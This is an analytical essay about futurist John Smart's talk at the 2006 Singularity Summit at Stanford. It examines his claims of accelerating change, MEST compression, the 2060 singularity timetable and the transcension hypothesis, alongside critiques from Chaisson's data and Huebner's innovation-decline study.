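# John Smart's Talk at the 2006 Singularity Summit at Stanford

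## The summit, the speaker and what is known of the talk

The Singularity Summit at Stanford was a one-day public conference on the possibility that machines will exceed human intelligence, and on what would follow if they did. It took place on Saturday 13 May 2006 in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium. John Smart, a futurist and president of the nonprofit Acceleration Studies Foundation, was one of eleven people who gave talks. His talk was titled "Searching for the Big Picture: Systems Theories of Accelerating Change". Accelerating change is the claim that the most complex systems have changed ever faster through cosmic, biological and technological history, from the first galaxies to computers.

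### The ideas behind the event

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines exceed human intelligence and forecasts based on past human behaviour stop working. The summit's printed programme, which Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006) reproduces, compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, "beyond which our models of the future cease to give reliable answers". The mathematician John von Neumann had made a similar remark in the 1950s. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its familiar form in a 1993 essay, where he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who gave the summit's keynote, instead defined the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast that human life changes irreversibly. The two definitions are not equivalent, because a very fast process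 can still be predictable, and Smart's theory depends on that possibility.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because each system can design a better successor. On the podcast episode *The Coming Transition in How Humanity Lives* (2024), the physicist Sean Carroll treats this loop as the basic idea behind Vinge's and Kurzweil's singularity. People already disagreed before the summit about how long the loop would take. Vinge's notes for a 2005 lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), distinguish a "soft takeoff", in which the transition lasts years and people may argue over when it began and ended, from a "hard" one. Kurzweil used the same question as the title of his summit talk.

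An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The term was in use among the organisers. Tyler Emerson, executive director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used it a month before the event in the comments under Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. He wrote there that the institute was not confident an intelligence explosion would turn out well, and that people should spend their time on whatever best reduced existential risk.

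### The day at Stanford

Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which covers computers, language and the mind, hosted the summit. The press release, which Yudkowsky posted on a futurist mailing list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), lists six co-sponsors: the Singularity Institute, Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, the hedge fund Clarium Capital Management, the design studio MINE, the Stanford Transhumanist Association and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics. Emerson moderated with Peter Thiel, the investor who ran Clarium.

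Accounts differ on whose event it was. The Singularity Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose archive page, *Singularity Summit*, credits MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel with founding the conference. But in April 2006 Emerson told Fight Aging! that it was a Stanford event and that the institute was only a co-sponsor. The accounts can both be true if Emerson's applies to the 2006 summit and MIRI's to the annual series that followed, which did belong to the institute.

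Admission was free with a reservation. Upcoming's events listing, *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), gave the capacity as around 1,800. The summit's publicist, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, reported more than 1,800 seats filled and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. The publicist had reason to round up, but CNN Money's *Readying a radical business plan* (2006) also described the university's largest auditorium as packed to capacity. MIRI's page says that later summits regularly drew more than 800 people, so Smart had one of the largest audiences in the series.

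The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives the talks in the order below, after an introduction by Emerson, Thiel and Todd Davies of the Symbolic Systems Program. Volunteers later used the list for transcribing the recordings.

| Speaker | Background | Talk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor, author of *The Singularity Is Near* | The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff? |
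| Douglas Hofstadter | Cognitive scientist, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* | Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher at Oxford | Artificial Intelligence and existential risks |
| Sebastian Thrun | Director of Stanford's AI laboratory | Toward human-level intelligence in autonomous cars |
| Cory Doctorow | Science-fiction novelist | Singularity or Dark Age? |
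| K. Eric Drexler | Nanotechnology pioneer | Productive Nanosystems: Toward a Super-Exponential Threshold in Physical Technology |
| Max More | Futurist | Cognitive and Emotional Singularities: Will Superintelligence come with Superwisdom? |
| Christine Peterson | Nanotechnology pioneer | Bringing Humanity and the Biosphere through the Singularity |
| John Smart | President of the Acceleration Studies Foundation | Searching for the Big Picture: Systems Theories of Accelerating Change |
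| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research fellow of the Singularity Institute | The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion |
| Bill McKibben | Author, speaking from Maine by a life-size video link | Being good enough |

Kurzweil then returned for a follow-up. MIRI's archive also holds recordings of two panel discussions. The press release also listed the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson as a speaker, but neither index has a talk under his name.

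The release listed a question for each of nine speakers. Bostrom was to ask whether superintelligence would help reduce existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war, and Yudkowsky was to ask how people could shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. The release gave no question for Smart, so the advance publicity doesn't show what his talk covered.

### Smart before the summit

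Before turning to futurism, Smart studied business and medicine at the University of California and was cofounder and chief executive of Hyperlearning, a fifty-employee test-preparation company that The Princeton Review bought in 1996, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor John M. Smart*. In 1999 he started SingularityWatch.com, which Edge's short biography, *John Smart*, calls the first website to explore the accelerating pace of change across all disciplines. He started a newsletter, *Accelerating Times*, in 2001. He and the futurist Mark Finnern also began a network of monthly discussion groups called Future Salons.

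Smart was listed as chairman of the Institute for Accelerating Change in 2003, and by 2006 he was president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation. The two appear to be the same organisation, since both names are attached to the same conference. The foundation's archival website gives 2003 as its founding year and describes three conferences at Stanford, all titled Accelerating Change. The 2003 meeting treated acceleration as a universal process. The 2004 meeting covered virtual worlds and their interface with the physical one, and the 2005 meeting covered artificial intelligence and "intelligence amplification", the use of machines to extend human thinking.

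By 2006, Smart had been holding conferences for this audience at Stanford for three years. Udell (2005) reported in *Accelerating Change 2005* that Vinge opened that year's conference. The computing pioneer Doug Engelbart also spoke there. The series stopped after 2005. In its own history, the foundation links its later return to research partly to the arrival of the Singularity Summit.

The website of Smart's second conference, *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004), placed the singularity 20 to 140 years away, depending on which theorist one believed. Smart himself was much more definite in public. On a panel in October 2004, Jurvetson noted down four of Smart's "provocative points" and posted them on a blog, in *More Things Change* (2004). Smart held that technology learns 100 million times faster than a person does, and that humans are catalysts of technological development who select among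 its possibilities but do not control it. He also held that automation accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of a person's pay, and that catastrophes speed up a society's immunity. The post gives no derivation for the 100 million figure or the 80 to 90 per cent figure.

Smart's longer arguments were already in print by then. The foundation's list of his writings, *Articles and Books*, includes a 2002 article on why no extraterrestrial civilisation has made itself visible and a 2004 summary, in about a thousand words, of the "developmental singularity", his term for the end state to which he thinks accelerating change leads. In 2005 he reviewed a paper that found worldwide innovation in decline, which would be a problem for any theory of acceleration.

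### The record of the talk

Smart's talk is better documented than most conference talks of its time, though nearly all of the record is audio, video or slides. Two months after the event, the attendee who wrote Science and Reason pointed readers to a coverage page with audio of every presentation and slides for most. The blog post *Evolutionary Development*, published on Not So Obvious on 25 October 2006, linked to both the audio and the slides of Smart's talk. In May 2007, Doctorow announced on Boing Boing that the Singularity Institute had put full video and audio of the summit online, and the Lifeboat Foundation's biography of Smart lists a video of him at the summit. MIRI's archive still lists an mp3 of his talk, but it offers a transcript for only one of the 2006 talks, Yudkowsky's.

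No transcript, abstract or slides from Smart's talk have been found. In the only known comment from a listener, on Daily Kos, Dick Lepre praises Smart's grasp of the whole subject but does not report any of his arguments. An account based on written sources therefore has to rely on the title, the October 2006 blog post and the nearest earlier lecture for which detailed notes survive.

That lecture took place on 20 May 2003, also at Stanford, before about thirty people in the lounge of a student residence. The notes by Chou (2003), in *Understanding the Singularity*, cover 37 slides. Smart began with the kinds of futures study and emphasized the kind that separates the inevitable from the changeable. He argued that most of the future is unpredictable but some parts are highly predictable, especially the growth of computing. "Computation is the only thing in the universe that doesn't slow down,"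 he said, according to the notes. He cited a biochemical parallel, the chemist Richard Dickerson's 1977 formula for the number of protein structures that scientists would have solved. It predicted 12,066 by late March 2001, and the actual count was 12,123.

Smart then presented what he called the developmental spiral, a list of ages, each shorter than the last. It starts with two million years for early humans and places agriculture at 7,000 years ago. The industrial age lasts 180 years and the information age 70, from 1950 to 2020. A "symbiotic" age of 30 years and an "autonomy" age of 10 follow, leading to a technological singularity in about 2060. A more detailed table divides the years since 1390 into scientific, industrial and computer revolutions, whose lengths fall in steps of 10 years from 110 to 10. Historical periods are seldom so regular, so the steps look like a choice about where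 to divide them. Smart's own slide text calls the last part of the scheme a "caricature".

In the remaining slides, Smart set his own curve beside those of the astronomer Carl Sagan, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, Vinge, and Gordon Moore, whose law describes the regular doubling of computing power for the same money. He distinguished evolution, which he described as random and contingent, from development, which he described as predictable. He ended with black holes, the birth of new universes and the absence of any sign of alien civilizations, and left the audience with questions, including how to tell evolutionary randomness from a developmental trajectory.

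Chou took these notes as a listener, and they contain errors. They place the dinosaurs in mid-September of Sagan's cosmic calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, but Sagan placed them in late December. They also date the scientific age from 1500 but give it a length that fits only a start in 1390. The notes are probably reliable on the order of topics, but they are weaker evidence for any single figure than Smart's own writing.

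How much of this he could repeat in 2006 depended partly on time. The 2003 lecture took about an hour and a half before questions. The summit ran from nine to five, according to Boing Boing's *Singularity conference at Stanford on May 13*, and included an introduction, twelve talks and two panels. Even with no lunch break, that leaves 32 minutes for each, so at the same pace Smart could have given at most about a third of the earlier lecture.

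The title is a clue to which third. The plural "Systems Theories" fits the part of the 2003 lecture where he showed other people's curves next to his own. "Big Picture" fits the cosmic scale, and one of the questions the Acceleration Studies Foundation had set for its 2005 conference was about "the universal story of accelerating change". A reasonable guess is that the talk surveyed several theories and ended with his own.

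It is less clear whether Smart also discussed the developmental singularity at the summit. Not So Obvious describes his idea that advanced civilisations withdraw into inner space, but never attributes it to the summit talk. The description appears in a general essay on extraterrestrial life that also draws on Kurzweil's book. Smart had published the idea in 2002 and would publish it again, so he certainly held it in May 2006, but that does not show that he discussed it in his half hour.

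The best-supported detail of the talk is its subject. The blogger, who had the audio and slides, labelled them a "presentation on MEST compression". This is Smart's name for the claim that each new level of complexity uses less matter, energy, space and time per unit of computation. He made the same claim in the middle of the 2003 lecture, tracing it through eight levels, from galaxies to a future artificial intelligence.

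## The claim that computation keeps getting denser and faster

No written record survives of how Smart argued for MEST compression at the summit. Chou's notes on the 2003 lecture contain an earlier version of the argument. *Evo Devo Universe?* (Smart, 2009), a chapter in NASA's *Cosmos and Culture*, sets it out at length. By then Smart had reordered the initials to STEM. The steps below come from those two texts, and he may have left any of them out of the talk.

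### From galaxies to computers

Smart begins with Sagan's cosmic calendar. If the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang fill one calendar year, a day stands for about 38 million years and a second for about 440 years. The Earth forms in early September. Our species appears about eleven minutes before midnight on 31 December, and everything since Galileo's telescope happens in the last second. Smart treats this crowding of events towards midnight as a fact about the universe that needs explaining. He also changes Sagan's J-shaped curve to a U, in which change was rapid just after the Big Bang, slowed for billions of years, and has sped up again over roughly the last six billion.

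In 2003 Smart listed eight substrates, his word for the physical systems that process information: galaxies, stars, planets, single cells, many-celled organisms with nerves, human culture, computers, and a future "hyperconscious" AI. In the NASA chapter he discusses the four resources in turn. In space, the most advanced activity has moved from matter spread through the whole universe to galaxies, then stars, planets, the living surface of one planet, and cities. In time, each stage has followed the last more quickly. In energy, each stage stores and changes information with weaker bonds, from nuclear forces through chemical bonds and the connections between neurons to the flow of electrons in a transistor. For matter, his examples include the tight folding of DNA and cities, which get more out of their materials than nomads do.

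Smart makes two claims. The first is that computation is getting denser, with more of it happening in each gram and cubic centimetre. The second is that it is getting more efficient, with each computation using fewer resources. Transistors have improved in both ways, which is probably why the two claims look like one.

Both claims need a unit of computation that applies to a galaxy as well as to a laptop, and there isn't one. On its 2004 conference site, the Acceleration Studies Foundation described the trend in resources "per standard computation, however defined". One can count a chip's operations, but the count for a star depends on which physical events one decides to call computing. Smart partly concedes this in the chapter, where he writes that the models "need to be made much more quantifiable and predictive". Space compression is also defined loosely enough to cover opposite cases.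 Smart includes both the concentration of advanced activity in cities and a digital network that spans the globe, the latter because it makes distance matter less.

The choice of milestones may also be biased. Smart responds that Kurzweil compiled 15 separate accounts of key events in the history of the Earth and humanity, and that they all show acceleration. He says each choice of events is subjective, but the pattern apparently isn't. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the compilers are modern and have a much richer record of the recent past, so they can choose independently and still share a bias. A scholar making such a list in 1600 would presumably have included more events from the years close to 1600.

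### Why computation is supposed to escape saturation

Bacteria in a dish double until food or space runs short, and then their growth curve flattens into an S. In the 2003 lecture, Smart attributed such slowdowns to limited resources within a niche and competition from species of similar complexity. He thought computation was exempt from both because each new substrate has no competitor at its own level and does the same work with fewer resources, which lets it keep growing where its predecessor stopped.

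Smart's model accounts for the fact that individual technologies saturate. Each one follows an S-curve, but the leading edge of computation jumps to a new technology with a steeper curve, and the sum of the curves keeps accelerating. His best evidence is the history of computing machinery. The 2003 slides cited 110 years of Moore's law across five technologies, usually listed as electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

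That record shows that such jumps have happened, but it doesn't show that a sixth technology will be ready when the fifth reaches its limits. Four jumps within one industry are also weak evidence for a law about galaxies. Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, quotes the innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi as saying of exponential growth that "It usually ends when it starts to matter."

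In 2003, Smart told his audience that computation never slows down. He was less absolute in his 2009 chapter, where he writes that acceleration cannot continue forever in a universe with finite resources, and that there must be a highest S-curve, beyond which black holes are the only computing platform left. Based on the physics papers he cites, he thinks computing might reach its limit within hundreds of years.

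### Energy flow as a measure of complexity

To put galaxies and computers on one scale, Smart borrows a number from Chaisson. Free energy rate density, Φ, is the energy flowing through a system per second, divided by the system's mass:

Φ = P / m

Here P is power in ergs per second and m is mass in grams. One watt is ten million ergs per second.

In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) calculates Φ for the Sun, which emits 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so Φ is 2 ergs per second per gram. His other figures allow the same calculation for the brain. A resting adult uses 1,680 kilocalories a day, or about 81 watts, and the brain takes up to a quarter of that, about 20 watts (2 × 10⁸ ergs per second). The brain makes up about 2 per cent of a 70-kilogram body, or 1,400 grams. Dividing its power by its mass gives about 145,000, close to Chaisson's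 150,000.

Smart's 2003 table, as Chou copied it, lists galaxies at 0.5, stars at 2, the early Earth at 75, plants at 900, animals at 20,000, brains at 150,000 and human culture at 500,000. Combustion engines are at 10⁶, jets at 10⁸ and Pentium chips at 10¹¹.

Much of the argument depends on the chip figure. In the NASA chapter, Smart calls Φ a measure of "marginal learning capacity" and says that computers are about ten million times ahead of human culture. But dividing 10¹¹ by 500,000 gives only 200,000. He gets ten million by assuming 10¹² for future computers and rounding culture down to 10⁵, though elsewhere in the chapter he puts modern technological society at 10⁷.

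The larger problem is that a processor's Φ depends almost entirely on how much of the machine one includes in the mass. The first three rows below use round figures for a processor of the late 1990s, which drew about 30 watts, and the last row uses Chaisson's figures for a desktop computer of about 1990.

| What counts as the computer | Power | Mass | Φ (erg/s/g) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The working layer of the silicon, a few micrometres thick | 30 W | 0.003 g | 10¹¹ |
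| The whole piece of silicon | 30 W | 0.3 g | 10⁹ |
| The processor with its housing and heat sink | 30 W | 300 g | 10⁶ |
| A complete desktop computer | 250 W | 13 kg | 2 × 10⁵ |

To reach 10¹¹, one therefore has to leave out about 99 per cent of the silicon and everything attached to it. But the brain's figure of 150,000 is for the whole organ, including the water that makes up about 80 per cent of it.

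In his 2012 paper, Chaisson uses complete machines. He puts ENIAC, the room-sized computer of the 1940s, at 64,000, the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s at 320,000 and a MacBook laptop at 280,000. Computers then lose their lead of ten million and are roughly level with brains and somewhat below human society, which Chaisson still puts at 500,000.

Smart's use of Φ has two further problems. The highest values in Chaisson's data belong to fighter aircraft, at up to 8.2 × 10⁷. Chaisson accepts that this makes advanced aircraft more complex than computers, but warns that Φ does not necessarily measure intelligence. It can't measure learning either, because fighter aircraft have values hundreds of times higher than the brain's but don't learn faster.

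Φ also doesn't show the trend that Smart wants it to show. According to Chaisson, the MacBook is roughly as fast as an early supercomputer. It uses 60 watts, whereas a single Cray-1 cabinet used about 22 kilowatts. This is a clear case of MEST compression, yet Φ fell slightly between the two machines because power and mass shrank together.

The old figure doesn't hold for newer hardware either. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 AI processors on the market in 2025, draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.4 tonnes. Its Φ is just under 900,000, three times the laptop's and about the same as Chaisson's value for a family car.

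Smart also derives the ten million figure from signal speed. Nerve signals travel at roughly 150 kilometres an hour and electronic ones, by his account, at the speed of light, a ratio of about seven million. Similar reasoning may explain his 2004 remark, recorded on steve.blog, that technology learns 100 million times faster than people do, though that is ten times his ten million figure. The ratio compares only signal speeds, and how fast a system learns also depends on its algorithms, its data and how long its experiments take.

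### Energy per operation and energy in total

The efficiency claim has better support, at least for computers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that leading AI hardware performs about 40 per cent more operations per joule each year, so its efficiency doubles about every two years. The trend Smart described has continued in the two decades since his talk.

But MEST compression is about the resources each computation uses. Total energy use is the energy per computation multiplied by the number of computations, and that number has grown faster than the energy per computation has fallen. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption. Their use had grown by about 12 per cent a year since 2017, and the agency expected it to more than double by 2030. If all the hardware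 in use improved at Epoch's rate, the amount of computing must have grown by more than half every year.

This weakens the argument about saturation. Computation escapes resource limits only if efficiency gains outpace demand, and so far demand has grown faster. A data centre waiting for a grid connection has met the same kind of resource limit that stops bacterial growth. Smart could answer that a later substrate will need much less power, but then computation's exemption from resource limits depends on a machine that nobody has built.

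There is also a floor under the energy cost of ordinary computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's B200, a leading AI processor of 2025, uses about 1,000 watts to perform some 2.25 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second. That is 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, 150 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

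However, an arithmetic operation erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, which is only a guess, the remaining gap is a factor of 150,000, or about 17 doublings. At one doubling every two years, chips would close it around 2060. If it erases 100, they would close it in the mid-2060s. Conventional computing would then run out of efficiency gains about when Smart expects change to be fastest.

The limit applies to erasure, so a reversible computer, which erases nothing, could in principle go below it. Smart may have had this in mind in 2003. Chou's notes credit Landauer with the view that computation has no minimum, but tie that view to the Planck scale, the smallest length in physics, which is unrelated to Landauer's result. In 2004, the Acceleration Studies Foundation also named the Planck scale as the only limit physicists could see. Mainstream chips erase bits, so they would reach Landauer's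 limit long before the Planck scale.

### Huebner's objection

While Smart was arguing that change accelerates, Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the Naval Air Warfare Center in California, counted inventions and found the reverse. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) takes 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published chronicle of science and technology, divides the number per year by world population, and fits a modified bell curve to the result. The curve peaks in 1873. US patents per person peaked around 1915.

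Huebner added up the area under the curve and estimated that humanity had reached 85 per cent of the technology that would ever be economically feasible, and would reach 95 per cent in 2038. He also projected that innovation per person would fall below its highest level in the Dark Ages in 2024. That year has passed, but testing the projection properly would require a new edition of the chronicle, compiled by the same standards.

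Smart's review of Huebner's paper accepted the decline as a real observation but disputed what it meant. One of his objections was that newer data put patents per head back at 95 per cent of the peak, according to a commenter who quotes him in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), an online discussion of the review. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) puts the recovery at 75 per cent in 1999, so Huebner's series had stopped in the middle of a steep rise. The correction is fair, but it doesn't help Smart much, because a return to the level of 1914 after ninety years is no net growth, let alone exponential growth.

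Smart also objected that machines now do much of the innovating, where people don't see it. He told Adler that an enormous amount of computation goes into a modern car's design, supply chain and manufacture, and that people no longer recognise this as innovation. Huebner replied that if the people who chronicle technology don't notice something, "then it is probably a minor event".

Smart has the stronger argument in this exchange. A good recent example of unseen progress is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests its own programs. DeepMind reported in May 2025 that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve was recovering about 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. That is worth a great deal of money, but few histories of technology would list it. Still, an appeal to unseen progress could explain away any slowdown. Eric Drexler, who would also speak at the summit,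 suggested a better test, which was to track capabilities such as transport speed, bandwidth and the cost of computing. He added that only some of these had followed exponential trends.

Huebner's choice to measure innovation per person matters more than either objection. He put the current rate at seven important developments per billion people per year, the same as in 1600. That works out to roughly four developments a year in 1600, when about 550 million people were alive, and 45 in 2005, when there were 6.4 billion. Total innovation had therefore sped up elevenfold, even though the average person contributed no more. Smart's theory is about the total, so the decline per person doesn't refute it. The 85 per cent figure is even less reliable, because Huebner compared only two curves, an endless exponential and a bell curve, and a bell curve has a limit built in.

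The decline per head seems real. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Huebner's series correlates at 0.865 with the one in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*, so the decline isn't an accident of one chronicle. Webster (2017) discusses work by the economists Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and their co-authors, who found low or declining productivity growth since the 1940s despite a rising number of researchers. Their best-known example is from Smart's own subject. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, but the graph of the trend in chips left out this increase, which made the progress look effortless.

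Huebner wrote that his data might instead reflect a limit of the human brain, not of technology, in which case artificial intelligence might raise the rate again. Gwern similarly argues in *long stagnation* that full AI could start an S-curve of its own, so diminishing returns to human research don't rule out a singularity. On this reading, Huebner and Smart hardly disagree about the past, since Smart's review suggested that human-initiated innovation naturally saturates as people's needs are met. Their remaining disagreement is over whether machines can take over the work.

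### The timetable to 2060

Smart's date for the singularity comes from the 2003 table of periods that shrink by ten years each. They start in 1390, so the end of the series is a matter of addition:

110 + 100 + 90 + … + 20 + 10 = 660, and 1390 + 660 = 2050

The rule stops working after that, because the next period would last zero years. Smart adds a final decade of "multiple autonomy revolutions", with cycles of five, two and one years, which brings his timeline to about 2060.

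Another rule fits the past about as well. Eight of the periods were over by 2003, with lengths running from 110 years down to 40. If each period lasts about 87 per cent as long as the one before, instead of ten years less, the eight lengths come out within nine years of Smart's. That is well inside the uncertainty about when a "second scientific revolution" began or ended. But the later periods shrink more slowly under this rule, which puts the singularity in about 2250. Smart's choice of rule therefore changes the date by two centuries. In 2005 he was less exact, giving Adler a range of 2040 to 2080.

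The table contains predictions that readers can now check. For 2020 to 2040, Smart expected people to deal with computers mainly through language and to use them to amplify their own intelligence. Chatbots built on large language models reached the general public in late 2022, early in that period. In the 2009 chapter he expected conversational interfaces within a decade, which was a few years too early. For 2040 to 2050 he predicted AI with "significant though still limited autonomy".

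That has come well ahead of schedule. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that the length of software tasks leading AI models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 AI agents were doing long programming jobs with little supervision. If the singularity means machines that exceed human intelligence, 2060 now looks late. The 2003 notes also include the condition that the AI claims to be self-aware, which measurements like METR's cannot settle.

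This supports Smart's general expectation more than his timetable. He was right that computing would keep getting cheaper and that machines would take on more of the work, at a time when Huebner expected technological progress to be running out. But a prediction is also wrong if the event arrives some fifteen years early. Moving the 2040s event earlier would shorten the period from 2020 to 2040, and the periods would no longer shrink by ten years each time.

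## From predictable development to the developmental singularity

Smart expects computers to keep getting denser, beyond any material limit at which they might otherwise stop. He bases this on biology, where some kinds of change, such as the growth of an embryo, have a fixed end. He extended the argument to black holes and new universes in the 2003 lecture, and developed it in papers from 2002 onwards. No surviving record shows how much of it he repeated at the summit.

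### Twins and their thumbprints

Smart distinguishes between evolution and development. He defines evolution as change that is random, branching and unpredictable. Development runs in one direction towards the same result, so anyone who has watched earlier cycles can predict it. A slide that Chou copied down in 2003, "The Twin's Thumbprints", gives identical twins as the key example. They have the same genes and body plan and mature at similar rates, which in Smart's terms is the result of development. Their fingerprints and the fine wiring of their brains differ because of evolution.

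Biologists use "evolution" and "development" more narrowly than Smart does. They normally treat natural selection as the core of evolution, but in the NASA chapter Smart reclassifies it as a product of evolution and development together. He also applies both words to stars, societies and the universe. He acknowledges the difference by dropping the hyphen from "evo-devo", the name of the biologists' field, to separate his own "speculative philosophy" from their "legitimate science".

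As a rule of thumb, Smart puts the mix at 95 per cent evolution and 5 per cent development. One of his examples is the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, in which perhaps 2 to 3 per cent of 13,000 genes belong to the slow-changing toolkit that builds the body. He thinks the rule explains why direction in history is so hard to see, since the small predictable signal is buried in noise. The rule also makes his theory hard to refute, because it allows nineteen out of twenty outcomes to be surprises.

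### Convergence and contingency

Development in embryos is easy to recognise because there are so many embryos. To find it in the history of life, Smart looks for separate lineages that arrived at the same design. He relies on the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who has collected examples such as eyes, jointed limbs and tool use. Physics explains some of them well. Anything that swims fast needs a streamlined shape, so Smart expects fins like a fish's on every Earth-like planet.

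He makes the same prediction for the 35 or so basic body plans of animals, which appeared by the early Cambrian, more than 500 million years ago. No new ones have appeared since. The body plans are weaker evidence because the same plan did not arise repeatedly in separate lineages. A plan that has never changed could be the best available or an early accident that later animals were stuck with.

The blog Not So Obvious, which linked to the audio and slides of the summit talk, uses the "dinosauroid" to extend the idea of convergence to intelligence. *Troodon* was a small Cretaceous hunter with forward-facing eyes and an unusually large brain for a dinosaur. The palaeontologist Dale Russell speculated that its line would have become intelligent if an impact had not wiped it out, and in 1982 he published a model of the result, an upright, tailless creature with a large round head. The post doesn't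 say whether Smart used the example in his talk. Using the model as evidence of convergence is circular, because Russell gave it its human shape. Birds, *Troodon*'s surviving relatives, offer a partial test. Some, such as crows and parrots, have become clever in the 66 million years since the impact, but none has built a machine.

Stephen Jay Gould argued the opposite in *Wonderful Life* (1989), writing that if one could replay the tape of life from the Cambrian, nothing like humans would be likely to appear again. Smart suggests settling the matter with fast-evolving organisms and names Richard Lenski's work on the bacterium *E. coli*. Since 1988 Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve populations from one ancestor under identical conditions. All twelve came to grow faster and make larger cells, as Smart would expect. But only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen,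 after about 31,500 generations. When the laboratory thawed older samples of that population and let them evolve again, the ability returned only in the later samples, which suggests that it depended on an earlier chance mutation. Other biologists have since produced citrate feeders within 100 generations by selecting for them directly, so the conditions of Lenski's experiment partly explain why the ability was so rare.

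Technological intelligence looks more like the citrate case, because it has appeared on Earth once. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver, whose estimates of the ages of Earth-like planets Smart uses, has argued that human-like intelligence is not a convergent feature, since continents isolated for tens of millions of years never produced it. A defender can answer that the first technological species prevents a second from emerging. That would explain why there is only one example, but we can still infer little from it about how likely intelligence is, because any species able to ask the question must have evolved intelligence. Smart writes, "Let us grant that bias exists and move on." He argues that such selection effects may not apply if the universe is built to develop observers, but this assumes the point at issue.

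Technology may not be the usual endpoint even where intelligence does evolve. Vinn (2026) argues in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?* that minds with good enough memories and close enough communion with each other would not need technology. Nobody knows of any such minds, but Smart's argument depends on machines, so he has to rule out this possibility as well.

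### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the steps from biology to black holes are these:

1. The universe develops as well as evolves, so some of its stages are predictable.
2. Intelligence is one of those stages, and so is the technology that outgrows it.
3. Intelligence keeps moving its computation to denser and more efficient scales.
4. The limit of that movement is a black hole, or something very like one.
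5. Such black holes may seed new universes, which would give intelligence a part in how universes reproduce.

Smart calls the end state the developmental singularity, and thinks intelligence would want to go there roughly out of boredom. He cites a 1981 estimate by the astronomer Martin Harwit, who used the rate at which astronomers rediscovered known kinds of object to judge how many kinds remained. On that basis Smart expects discoveries in outer space to run out as early as 2200, after which a civilisation would learn more from its own simulations. Since 1981 astronomers have found dark energy, fast radio bursts and, with a new type of instrument, gravitational waves. It is hard for Harwit's method to account for instruments that nobody has thought of yet.

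The emphasis of the argument shifted over ten years. Smart's 2002 article was called "Answering the Fermi Paradox". According to *Practical Cosmology*, a mailing-list post from that June (Prisco, 2002), Smart argued that civilisations learn to leave space-time for "a more attractive environment" soon after they learn to contact others, and then do so. Leaving sounds like a choice in that version, but by the next year Smart was asking in his slides whether intelligent life was making a local black hole that would "bounce" into a new universe. The Acceleration Studies Foundation lists the 2004 summary under the title "What I Believe But Cannot Prove".

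In the 2008 chapter, Smart placed the idea inside two broader hypotheses, that the universe processes information and that it evolves and develops. He warned that each hypothesis was more speculative than the broader one containing it. He first presented the idea at an academic venue in 2010, at a Royal Society conference on extraterrestrial life, according to Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*. The last of the four main texts is the 2012 journal paper, which circulated a year earlier as a draft, Smart (2011), in *The Transcension Hypothesis*. It adds proposals for what astronomers should look for and makes the strongest claim, in its subtitle, that sufficiently advanced civilisations "invariably leave our universe". By 2021, Smart wrote only that they "may be" fated to turn inward.

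### Universes that reproduce

In the 1980s Stephen Hawking and other physicists suggested that new universes might form inside black holes. The philosopher Quentin Smith in 1990 and the physicist Lee Smolin in 1992 independently proposed a kind of natural selection among such universes, as the NASA chapter recounts. Smolin, whose version is known as cosmological natural selection, wanted to explain why the constants of physics seem so well suited to stars, chemistry and life. He supposed that matter collapsing into a black hole bounces before reaching infinite density and expands into a new universe that can't be seen from the old one. The new universe's constants differ slightly from those of its parent. A universe whose constants produce many black holes has many offspring with similar constants, so after many generations most universes produce many black holes. As ProSocial World (2016)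 puts it, universes become "selfish" in the same sense as genes. Life plays no part in this process and is a by-product of the carbon and long-lived stars that also help to make black holes.

Nobody can observe the other universes, but Smolin found a way to test the theory in this one. If our universe is typical, almost any small change to its constants should reduce the number of black holes. According to the NASA chapter, he had used simple models to check 8 of about 20 constants by the mid-1990s and found no evidence against the theory.

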